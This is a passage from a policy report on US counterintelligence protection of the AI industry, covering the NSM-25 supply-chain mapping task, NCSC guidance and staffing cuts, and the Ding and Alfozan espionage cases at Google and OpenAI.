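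Biden gave the task to ODNI, and section 3.2 does not mention NCSC, but NCSC was the natural part of ODNI to lead it. The center's Supply Chain and Cyber Directorate is meant to use counterintelligence expertise to guide and coordinate decisions about risk, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Mission Statement*. Other parts of ODNI could also have led the task, including the economic security office that had worked with NCSC on its bulletin about investors.

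NCSC could not have done this work alone. It knows how foreign services infiltrate suppliers, but the Energy Department knows more about which power equipment is scarce, and the Commerce Department knows more about who buys which chips. Biden had also asked the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House, to assess the strengths and weaknesses of the American AI industry by the same April deadline. The topics he suggested included chip packaging, electricity, capital and skilled workers.

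The task drew less attention than the effort to keep advanced chip technology away from China. Michael Depp, another of the CNAS commentators, said this was because much of the AI supply chain runs through allied countries. He thought the task needed more consideration, and pointed to recent Israeli supply-chain attacks and to fears that bad weather would halt production. In September 2024, a month before the memorandum, thousands of booby-trapped pagers exploded in Lebanon, carried by people who believed they had bought them from an ordinary supplier.

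### What such a map could look like

A simple version of ODNI's map would cover an AI model's supply chain from chip design to where the developer stores the weights. The table gives a rough outline, but a real map would have hundreds of entries.

| Stage | How hard it is to replace | Foreign exposure | A plausible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A few firms design the leading AI chips, and a new design takes years | Engineers and partners in many countries | An employee copies the designs |
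| Manufacturing | One company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, and a new factory takes years to build | Its most advanced production is concentrated in Taiwan | A Chinese blockade stops shipments |
| Packaging | Few factories can join processors to fast memory in large numbers | Most are in East Asia | An insider sabotages a production line |
| Data center | A developer can move to another site, but finding enough capacity may take months | Imported equipment, and contractors with remote access | Hackers take over the software that manages the servers |
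| Power | Large transformers can take years to arrive | The United States imports many of them | Saboteurs damage a substation |
| Stored weights | The developer can restore a backup within hours | Copies may sit in several countries | Someone steals a copy |

A node is more likely to be critical if it has few suppliers, takes a long time to replace and is within reach of a hostile government. The number of suppliers alone can mislead, because stock and substitutes also affect how much harm a disruption does. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 chips a month, all packaged at one factory, and keeps two months' supply in stock. If the factory closes for six months, the developer will be 40,000 chips short. If a second factory can take on half the work once the stock runs out, the shortfall will be 20,000. In either case the chips already installed will keep running, so the closure will delay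 the developer's next model but not shut down its current ones.

Suppliers that look independent may also rely on the same company further up the chain. The makers of the most advanced chips all buy crucial machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, from the Dutch company ASML. A buyer that splits its orders between two of these chipmakers therefore still depends on ASML. To find these shared suppliers, officials mapping the supply chain have to ask each company who supplies it, which many companies consider confidential.

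A supplier's foreign exposure depends on more than whether it is abroad. ASML is in an allied country far from China's armed forces, while a factory in Taiwan is within their range. A domestic supplier can also be exposed if it relies on foreign software or gives foreign contractors remote access.

Shortages can increase the exposure, because a company that cannot get enough memory chips from its usual suppliers may be tempted to buy from Chinese ones. In June 2026 the Pentagon put two Chinese memory makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies, back on its list of companies linked to China's military. In a Hudson Institute commentary, Sobolik supported the decision and argued that both companies pose espionage risks to American defence supply chains.

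Stored weights don't fit these tests. A developer that loses them can quickly restore them from a backup, and no foreign supplier is involved, so a map based on scarcity would rank them near the bottom. But the developer can't recall a stolen copy. A good map would therefore rank each node by what a foreign government would gain from it as well as what Americans would lose if it failed. That would put the weights near the top, along with chip designs.

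### NCSC's supply-chain guides

NCSC had already published supply-chain advice for companies in general. On April 1, 2024, it began a month-long awareness campaign with several government departments. According to ODNI's *NCSC and Partners Launch National Supply Chain Integrity Month 2024* (2024), the campaign aimed to get organisations to consider security when buying goods and services, in their computer networks and across the whole business. NCSC planned public events with industry and classified discussions within the intelligence community.

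The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Risks from Foreign Adversarial Exposure* (2024), issued the same day, is closer to what an AI developer would need. It lists AI and semiconductors among the fields in which China wants to become self-reliant, and warns that an adversary whose hacking fails may try to use suppliers, investments or insiders instead. It also explains several government restrictions on Chinese suppliers, including the Pentagon list and a ban on federal purchases of products that contain chips from certain Chinese manufacturers.

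Most of these restrictions apply to government agencies and their contractors, but NCSC suggested that other companies could adopt similar measures. A developer could check the makers of its memory chips and network equipment against the lists in an afternoon, but the lists would not show which components would do the most harm if lost, or whether an approved supplier depended on a hostile one.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center then published its main guide, *Protecting Critical Supply Chains* (2024), on September 26. It covers the threats, who in an organisation should be accountable for supply-chain risk, and how to evaluate a program for managing it. This is useful for a company new to the subject. But a frontier developer could follow all of it and still not know that its rivals relied on the same packaging factory, because each company sees only its own contracts.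 Government agencies can combine information from many companies, so it made sense to ask ODNI for the map.

All these guides came out before Biden signed NSM-25, so they cannot have resulted from it. In September 2026, NCSC's resources page still listed only five supply-chain publications, all from 2024 and none about AI.

### How safe the data centers are

Data centers would have been among the hardest parts of the supply chain to map. They hold scarce chips and the weights of valuable models, they use a lot of electricity, and many people have some kind of access to them. A builder could plant a device before the site opens, a technician could copy data from a server, and a hacker who got into the cooling system could force the machines to shut down. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, noted that protecting computing resources means protecting the servers, software, networks, and power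 and cooling equipment as well as the chips.

Janet Egan wrote in the CNAS commentary that data-center operators have good business reasons to take security seriously, but are unlikely to be able to fully fend off the most capable state hackers unless national security agencies become more involved. This was her expert judgment, and she did not report tests of particular data centers or estimate how often such attacks succeed.

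ODNI was better placed to produce something more detailed, because intelligence agencies know which operators foreign services have tried to enter, and the Energy and Homeland Security departments know a lot about the physical weaknesses of large sites. ODNI does not appear to have published such an assessment. The danger has probably grown since then. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that data centers had become more attractive targets in times of geopolitical tension.

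### What the agencies delivered

Both deadlines fell after Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. Vivek Chilukuri, who directed the technology program at CNAS, had pointed out in October that any deadline after that date would depend on the next administration. On his first day, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that had called for the memorandum. Three days later, a day after the review of intelligence priorities was due, he ordered a review of the actions agencies had taken under the revoked order. NSM-25 remained formally in force, but ODNI officials had good reason to wonder whether the White House still wanted the work.

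ODNI does not appear to have published a list of critical nodes or a summary of one, and no official appears to have described the results in public testimony. There is no public account of the review of intelligence priorities either.

The agencies may still have acted. In NSM-25, Biden required officials to publish some of their work, such as a framework for the government's own use of AI, but not their work under section 3.2. Intelligence priorities are normally secret because a foreign service that knew them could tell where it was being watched. A list of critical nodes would be at least as sensitive, since it could show a saboteur, for example, the one substation that three large data centers depended on.

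In an earlier memorandum, from April 2024, Biden ordered officials to draw up a similar non-public list. It was to identify the organisations most important to the country's critical infrastructure and help agencies decide where to focus, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*.

ODNI could still have released a general summary. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *ICT Supply Chain Spotlight* (2022) offered a model: it summarised a published government assessment of the supply chains behind American information and communications technology and highlighted the counterintelligence risks. In a similar summary for AI, ODNI could have told companies that packaging or transformers were a particular concern without naming any sites.

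It is just as possible that ODNI began the work and dropped it, or never started. Biden told ODNI to send the president a report within 270 days, by July 21, 2025, and every year afterwards for at least five years, detailing what the intelligence agencies had done about every task in the memorandum. That report would be the best evidence, since it should show whether the list exists. If ODNI never wrote the report, it may well not have finished the list either. The congressional intelligence committees could ask ODNI about both.

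Later government action on supply chains does not settle the question. For example, the State Department's Pax Silica initiative brings allies together to secure supplies of semiconductors and critical minerals, according to an Atlantic Council brief. Officials could have based the initiative on ODNI's findings, but they could equally have acted without them, since the weaknesses in both supply chains are widely known. The brief also warned that funding problems at CISA and other disruptions had reduced the government's ability to deal with risks to the AI supply chain, so agencies may have lacked the staff to act on even a finished map.

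A secret list may have done little to protect companies. A packaging firm that ODNI had marked as critical would be safer only if someone told it, helped it improve its security or watched for threats against it. Some of that may have happened in private, but the public record does not show that any AI developer or supplier received a warning because of section 3.2.

### The end of NSM-25

On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justifies the change by saying that Biden's memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. Those complaints concern how the government buys and uses AI, and the administration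 gave no reason for ending the work on foreign spies and supply chains.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen, a former NSA official, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change between the two memorandums in the policies that affect national security agencies. That is true of much of the text, but less so of the tasks in section 3.2. The public part of NSPM-11 does not order anyone to identify critical nodes in the AI supply chain or list the ways a foreign actor could attack them. It also does not order a review of intelligence priorities to improve the detection of threats to AI companies, instruct the committee on foreign investment, or mention critical technical artifacts.

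Besides ordering partnerships with willing AI companies, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection and analysis on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. This is a different subject from foreign spying on American AI. An analyst could carry out that order by studying how well a new Chinese model writes code, without looking for anyone who passed an American company's training methods to its developers.

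Trump promised to build a supply chain for the government's AI that an adversary could not cut in a conflict. He also ordered a strategy for securing the country's most critical AI systems, with basic security practices for national security agencies. Both efforts emphasize AI that the government relies on, so they could leave out a factory that supplies only commercial data centers, even if it is just as important to a frontier developer.

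Some of the missing tasks may have survived elsewhere. Trump ordered a classified annex by September 3, 2026, and it could contain a new order to map the supply chain. The committee on foreign investment can still examine deals that would expose sensitive technology, because its powers come from other laws and orders. If ODNI made a list of critical nodes, officials may still be using it, but the public text no longer requires them to update it. A list from April 2025 would not include data centers built since then.

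## A theft at Google and an alleged bugging at OpenAI

Biden's memorandum listed the use of insiders among the methods foreign states had used to obtain American technology. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco have charged two engineers who worked at leading AI companies. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets from Google. Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, denies a charge of secretly recording conversations there and has not yet stood trial. In both cases, the company appears to have noticed the problem before the government did.

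### What Ding took from Google

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from the company's network to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

The documents described how Google builds and runs the computers that train its models. They covered its own AI chips, its systems based on graphics processors, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Unlike stolen model weights, these designs could have helped a rival train many models. Google had hoped that some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google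 engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Around June 2022, soon after the copying began, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer at a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive, while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

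According to the original indictment, from March 2024, Ding pasted text from Google's source files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Two thousand pages over eleven months averages about six pages a day, so an alert for unusually large downloads could easily have missed him.

### How Google found out

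According to the indictment, Google first caught Ding in early December 2023, when it detected him uploading files from China to another personal account. He told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. He kept his access to Google's network, and a few days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. Trial evidence showed that he also downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would have been after he signed the statement.

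Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese startup at a November investor conference in Beijing. The company then cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his past network activity. It first found the uploads in that search, 19 months after they began. FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

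No public document suggests that the government had warned Google about Ding. Such a warning is unlikely, because in early December Google questioned him, accepted his explanation and left his access in place, which it would hardly have done after hearing from the FBI. NCSC had given the industry a general warning in October 2021, seven months before the first upload, when it put AI on its list of five technologies to protect. But Google could not have learned from that which of its many thousands of engineers to look at.

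An intelligence agency might have had a better chance of noticing what Ding did in China. He pitched to investors there and, in late 2023, applied to a government talent program in Shanghai. NCSC has since published bulletins about startup contests and talent programs, so its analysts study them. Google learned of the Beijing conference about five weeks after it took place, and there is no public evidence that any agency learned of it sooner.

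### The verdict and the partial acquittal

On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Rozhavsky, the FBI's counterintelligence chief, called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, described it similarly in the title of *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

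That description became outdated less than seven months later, on August 20, when Judge Vince Chhabria, who had presided over the trial, acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He let the seven trade-secret counts stand.

Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to the Shanghai program, in which he promised to help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level". They also presented evidence that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Judge Chhabria found this evidence insufficient. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

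The case is therefore good evidence that an engineer stole AI secrets to build a business in China, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state was behind it. Accounts that still cite it as an espionage conviction, including IANS's summary of the December 2026 New York Times investigation, are out of date. The acquittal may not be final, because prosecutors can appeal this kind of ruling to have the jury's verdict restored.

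Each remaining count carries up to ten years in prison. The court set sentencing for September 1, and by October Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Defendants normally appeal after sentencing, so the court has probably sentenced him.

In the same month, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in his business network, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The sanctions can make it harder for those entities to deal with American companies, but they came about three and a half years after the last upload in the trade-secret case. The Justice Department's statement on the verdict does not report that anyone in China built a supercomputer with the documents, and the trial did not need to settle whether anyone had.

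### The recorder in the conference room

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. He had studied at MIT and Berkeley and worked at Meta, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in Kanchwala's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* Prosecutors say security cameras filmed him planting a recorder in an executive conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on October 5, 2026, and that he was not authorized to enter the room. Someone had plugged the device into a USB port on the back of a television and covered it with toilet paper, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says Saudi citizen arrested over hidden recording device in office* (2026).

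OpenAI said it reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed the employee (Lacsina, *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*). The arrest followed on October 9. OpenAI also said it had no indication that anyone had stolen customer data (Pandey, *Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found*). By the company's account, then, the first warning came from OpenAI, and there is no public sign that the government had told the company anything about Alfozan beforehand.

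OpenAI seems to have found this device within days, but prosecutors later alleged that the recording had gone on for longer, which would mean OpenAI missed earlier recordings. They said investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, some as recent as September 2026. At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may have contained trade secrets. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Prosecutors also alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

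Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can prove that offence without showing why he recorded a conversation or for whom. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. They say what he meant to do with the audio files "remains under investigation".

That makes Clayton's comments to CNBC in October look premature. A week after the arrest, the Director of National Intelligence connected the case to efforts to overtake American AI. In November, Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, told the court that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge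 Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

### The argument over his release

Most of the public evidence about Alfozan's links to Saudi Arabia has come out in a dispute over whether he would flee before trial. In October, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Tse noted that the Saudi government had offered to pay a "possibly limitless" part of the bail and had bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for Alfozan's wife and child.

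Tse reversed himself on November 24 and allowed Alfozan to leave jail with an ankle monitor on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to put up half, and three longtime friends were to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). News accounts give different reasons for the change. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributed it to insufficient evidence that Alfozan had spied for Saudi Arabia. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Tse saw no imminent flight risk. It also reported that the trial would begin in January 2027.

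The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. They said he had used WhatsApp to discuss Saudi AI projects with the member of the royal family and had also been in touch with the country's communications ministry. In May 2026 the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100". A government hoping to bring a talented citizen home might well send such a message, so the exchange is stronger evidence of a place to flee to than of spying. His lawyer says he has complied with all his release conditions and will not flee.

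The court set a December 3 hearing on the request, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The latest reported ruling is Tse's November 24 decision.

An older case helps explain the prosecutors' concern. According to a 2018 New York Times report, Western intelligence officials warned Twitter in late 2015 that Saudi operatives were cultivating one of its engineers, Ali Alzabarah. Twitter questioned him and put him on leave, and he went to Saudi Arabia almost at once. Prosecutors did not charge him until 2019. The government had noticed the threat first, and its warning allowed Twitter to protect its data, but Alzabarah was gone before anyone could arrest him.

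### The breach OpenAI did not report

OpenAI went to the FBI quickly in October 2026, but it had not done so after a breach in early 2023. In that breach, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and stole details about its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people familiar with it.

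OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider it a threat to national security.

The executives may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but a private hacker can still sell what he steals to a government. Working out who is behind an intrusion is also difficult, and the FBI and NSA can compare it with others that a single company never sees. Because OpenAI kept the matter to itself, the agencies could not check its conclusion or use the intrusion as evidence about who was trying to get into AI companies.

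After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the memo was part of the reason, which the company denied.

A company can have ordinary reasons for staying quiet. An investigation takes up employees' time and may become public, which can worry customers and investors. A company can also dismiss a suspect or sue. Steptoe's lawyers observed that civil lawsuits over trade secrets had risen significantly, and advised companies to decide in advance when to bring in law enforcement. A written rule would have helped OpenAI in 2023, because its executives would not have had to decide in the middle of a crisis.

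Agencies withhold information to protect their sources, and companies do the same to protect their business. As a result, a hacker who tries the same method at three AI developers may face three separate investigations, each with only part of the information.

### Approaches to employees

Foreign services can also try to befriend people who work at AI companies. The New York Times published an investigation of such attempts on December 2, 2026, based on court files and interviews with more than 20 people, including security specialists, staff at the companies and former investigators. The article described threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China, and reported that the Trump administration had disbanded a strike force set up to fight technology theft.

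The Google engineer who met a suspicious woman at a New York gym spoke to the newspaper on condition of anonymity. According to IANS, a second person confirmed his account, which makes it more likely that the encounter happened as he described. The suspicion that the woman was a spy rests on the judgment of Google's security team, which has not published its evidence. One member of the team estimated that suspected honey traps (attempts to use romance or sex to get at secrets) had nearly doubled, but no one has published the number of incidents, so the increase could be from five to nine or from fifty to ninety.

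Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave their employees advice about such approaches in 2026, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Much of this is hard to follow, since researchers go to conferences largely to meet people they don't know. Asking employees to report odd encounters is easier, and the gym case shows that it can work even when, like the engineer, they have no proof and only a sense that something "felt off".

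Some approaches are openly hostile. According to Constantin, prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US military.

### The companies' own counterintelligence teams

The largest AI developers are building teams that do some of a counterintelligence agency's work. The Financial Times described defences at three of them on November 24, 2026, according to Constantin's summary.

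OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and keeps private meeting rooms separate from those open to visitors. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

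The Financial Times relied on an unnamed person familiar with each company's plans, but other facts are on the record. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

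Anthropic also discussed the threat in the filing for its initial public offering. It said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that foreign governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Companies list a wide range of risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic said the applications under false identities had already happened. It didn't disclose in the filing how many of these applicants there were or whether it had hired any.

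Separate zones and turnstiles might have kept Alfozan, an engineer, out of an executive conference room, if prosecutors are right that he had no legitimate reason to be there. It is unclear which of OpenAI's barriers were in place by October 5. Such barriers would not have stopped Ding, who was allowed to read many of the documents he copied. Stopping someone like him takes monitoring that can detect slow copying, and a team that checks whether employees are also running companies abroad.

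Even with former intelligence officers on its staff, Anthropic cannot search Chinese government databases, read a foreign intelligence service's messages, or force a job applicant's past contacts to answer questions. The government offered companies help with vetting in June 2026.

### Suspicion based on origin

Both Ding and Alfozan are foreign citizens, and government warnings often name the countries whose intelligence services are most active. Such cases and warnings could lead companies and investigators to suspect employees because of where they come from.

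In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes. MIT Technology Review examined the cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of all the defendants, though many of the others were outside the country. In many of the later cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding ties to China but not of spying. Agents arrested one of these academics, the MIT engineering professor Gang Chen, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

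The Justice Department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had not found that bias drove prosecutors' decisions. He conceded that grouping cases by country had created a harmful perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. Under the new approach, prosecutors were to pursue threats from several countries and look more closely at the evidence of intent before charging academics.

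National origin is also a poor guide to who is a spy. Suppose a developer employs 2,000 people born abroad, and two of them are passing secrets to a foreign government. If its security team treated all 2,000 as suspects, it would be wrong about 1,998 of them, and it would give less attention to an American-born engineer who had accepted money from a fake consultancy.

It could also discourage useful reports. ODNI has warned that China and Iran may pressure their citizens abroad to describe the research they do. If police in China visit an engineer's parents, her company's security team would want to know, but she will probably keep quiet if she expects to lose her access or her job for mentioning it.

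Agencies answer the objection mainly by telling companies, as NCSC's guidance does, to look at behaviour such as unexplained downloads or undisclosed outside work. The government also enforces the law against discrimination. In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay a penalty after the Justice Department found that the company had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents in its export-control checks. At the same time, the department published guidance explaining that export rules do not allow employers to limit jobs to US citizens.

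Companies can answer it by applying the same rules to everyone. The access controls and monitoring that Anthropic describes can work without information about where an employee was born. Vetting is harder to keep neutral, because a reviewer who looks for foreign relatives, travel and bank accounts will find more of them among immigrants. Outsiders cannot tell how often such findings keep someone from being hired, because companies do not publish how many applicants they reject on security grounds or where those applicants come from.

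According to the Times investigation, some companies had discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad because they thought these men were the most likely targets of honey traps. California law also forbids employers to discriminate by sex or marital status, so the excluded employees could sue a company that adopted this policy.

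## Cuts to the counterintelligence center and the plans to rebuild it

Google and OpenAI appear to have noticed trouble among their staff without government help, but smaller AI companies depend more on outside warnings, such as those from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC). Senators concluded in 2022 that NCSC was poorly equipped for its work. Since then, its parent office has lost hundreds of staff, and members of Congress have proposed absorbing the center into the FBI or replacing it with a much stronger one.

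### The Senate's 2022 assessment

After two years of staff research, the Senate Intelligence Committee published *Organizational Assessment* (2022), a redacted study of NCSC, on September 20, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law makes NCSC's director the head of counterintelligence for the whole government, but *Organizational Assessment* reports that officials, including some at NCSC, disagreed about what that job covered.

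They disagreed, for instance, about whether private companies belonged in the system that NCSC leads, and it was unclear whether hacking by foreign states counted as a counterintelligence matter. If a foreign service broke into an AI developer's network to steal model weights, officials could have argued that cybersecurity agencies should handle the attack and that NCSC was not responsible for the developer.

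Officials were also split over NCSC's basic purpose. Traditional counterintelligence protects the intelligence agencies' own secrets and operations, while strategic counterintelligence uses all the country's resources to defend the United States as a whole. An AI company clearly benefits only from the strategic kind. Michelle Van Cleave, the first head of the office that became NCSC, told the committee that "there is no agreed-upon understanding of what NCSC is supposed to do". In *Statement for the Record* (Van Cleave, 2022), her written testimony for a hearing the next day, she concluded that the office had failed to achieve the main goals Congress had set for it.

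NCSC had no power over companies and could not help pay for their security programs. Its officials told the committee that their influence over other agencies came largely from personal relationships.

Hiring at NCSC was slow. Borrowing someone from another agency could take more than two months, and recruiting from outside took 12 to 18 months, so some candidates took other jobs. ODNI controlled NCSC's budget, which the committee called small for the center's mission, and could divert the money to other priorities. By July 2022, NCSC had lacked a permanent director for over a year, so it was under a temporary head when it began its campaign to warn AI companies in October 2021.

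The committee described a "disconnect" between where the country's valuable information was and what the counterintelligence system protected. Companies and universities were much easier targets than intelligence agencies, but the system had developed to guard the agencies.

The study relied heavily on the opinions of counterintelligence officials, who may be inclined to think their field deserves more money and power. It credited NCSC with progress in bringing the agencies' separate efforts together. The officials disagreed on a remedy. Some wanted to keep NCSC inside the intelligence community, and others wanted it to extend its work to the rest of government. William Evanina, a former director of the center, called for an independent agency.

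In one recommendation, the committee asked NCSC and ODNI to decide what part each intelligence agency should play in protecting companies and other outside organisations that foreign services target for their technology. Nearly four years later, former officials still saw a serious gap. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", as DiMolfetta reported. He blamed the long focus on terrorism after 2001, which drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms.

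### The cuts of 2025

In the first months of Trump's second term, a reorganisation removed most of NCSC's senior managers. A former senior official cited in Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* said one acting director had replaced six senior directors and assistant directors. John Schindler, a former NSA analyst, wrote in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Follow Rick Crawford's plan to fix counterintelligence*, that the number of directors fell from five to one.

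On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a wider plan called ODNI 2.0. According to ODNI (2025), the plan would shrink the whole office by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year.

Press figures point to a smaller reduction. Defense One (2025) reported that ODNI had slightly fewer than 2,000 employees when the administration took office and about 1,500 by August. The additional cut would bring the total reduction to about 35 percent, leaving roughly 1,300. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard approves plans to cut ODNI roles* (2025) also gave a final figure of about 1,300, but started from 1,800, which makes the reduction 28 percent. Some of the difference may come from ODNI's totals including staff on loan from other agencies. ODNI has not published a separate figure for NCSC, and the Senate committee blacked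 out parts of its 2022 passages on the center's staffing, so outsiders cannot work out how many people the center lost.

In September, Defense One reported that ODNI was considering deeper cuts to NCSC, or even closing it. Its sources, who included two officials and several former senior intelligence officials, said that only Congress could abolish the center, but that ODNI could cut it until little more than the name remained.

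The center did not close. George "Wes" Street, a career counterintelligence officer, became its director that month after the Senate confirmed him, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Welcomes George W. Street* (2025). ODNI still listed him as director in July 2026, and NCSC kept publishing bulletins for companies and universities. It is less clear whether the deeper staff cuts went ahead.

NCSC may now put less emphasis on companies. An older NCSC web page, *How We Work*, described the center's role as supporting the government and "U.S. private sector entities at risk" from foreign intelligence services. The description on ODNI's site in September 2026 starts with coordinating the government's own counterintelligence and security work, followed by protecting classified information. This change in wording is weak evidence, especially since the center was still writing for startups. Schindler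 also wrote that NCSC's X account, which the center had used to reach private industry, posted far less after Gabbard took office and then disappeared. An account that seemed to be Street's personal one replaced it.

Jay Clayton, who has since succeeded Gabbard, was already leading the White House AI task force in November, when *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that he would also run the cyber office while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, waited for Senate confirmation. Holding all three jobs could make it easier for him to coordinate help for an AI developer, but it also leaves him less time to rebuild a small center.

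### Why ODNI wanted to be smaller

Gabbard based her case for the plan on duplication, size and cost. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan argued that the office had become "bloated" over 20 years and had taken on tasks outside its mandate. The office also complained of leaks and of officials using intelligence for political ends.

The duplication argument was most relevant to AI companies when ODNI applied it to the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which combined what different agencies knew about foreign hacking. ODNI wanted to move the center's main functions to other parts of the office. It argued that the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, already followed cyber threats, and that many other government bodies coordinated the response. ODNI did not call NCSC redundant, and it cited NCSC's work on foreign influence as a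 reason to break up a different center.

ODNI gave NCSC three tasks: reforming security clearances, deterring counterintelligence threats, and overseeing investigations of leaks of classified information and the damage the leaks cause. Senators had found that the center was trying to do too much without a settled purpose, so a narrower list could help it. Clearance reform could also help AI companies if their security chiefs got clearances sooner. Leak investigations, however, protect the government's own secrets. The work on deterrence could cover threats to companies, but ODNI did not mention companies.

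The cost argument is harder to apply to NCSC. ODNI gave figures for four of its changes, totaling about $86 million a year, or roughly an eighth of the promised $700 million. It gave no figure for NCSC, whose budget senators had already considered too small.

### What former officials feared

The officials told Defense One that the changes across the intelligence agencies were exposing businesses, as well as the government, to new espionage threats. Their main concern about NCSC was that it would lose the ability to combine information. The center had used several agencies' reports to build a picture of Chinese efforts to recruit scientists and technical workers in important industries. It had also revealed hidden attempts by China's government to own or control companies outside China.

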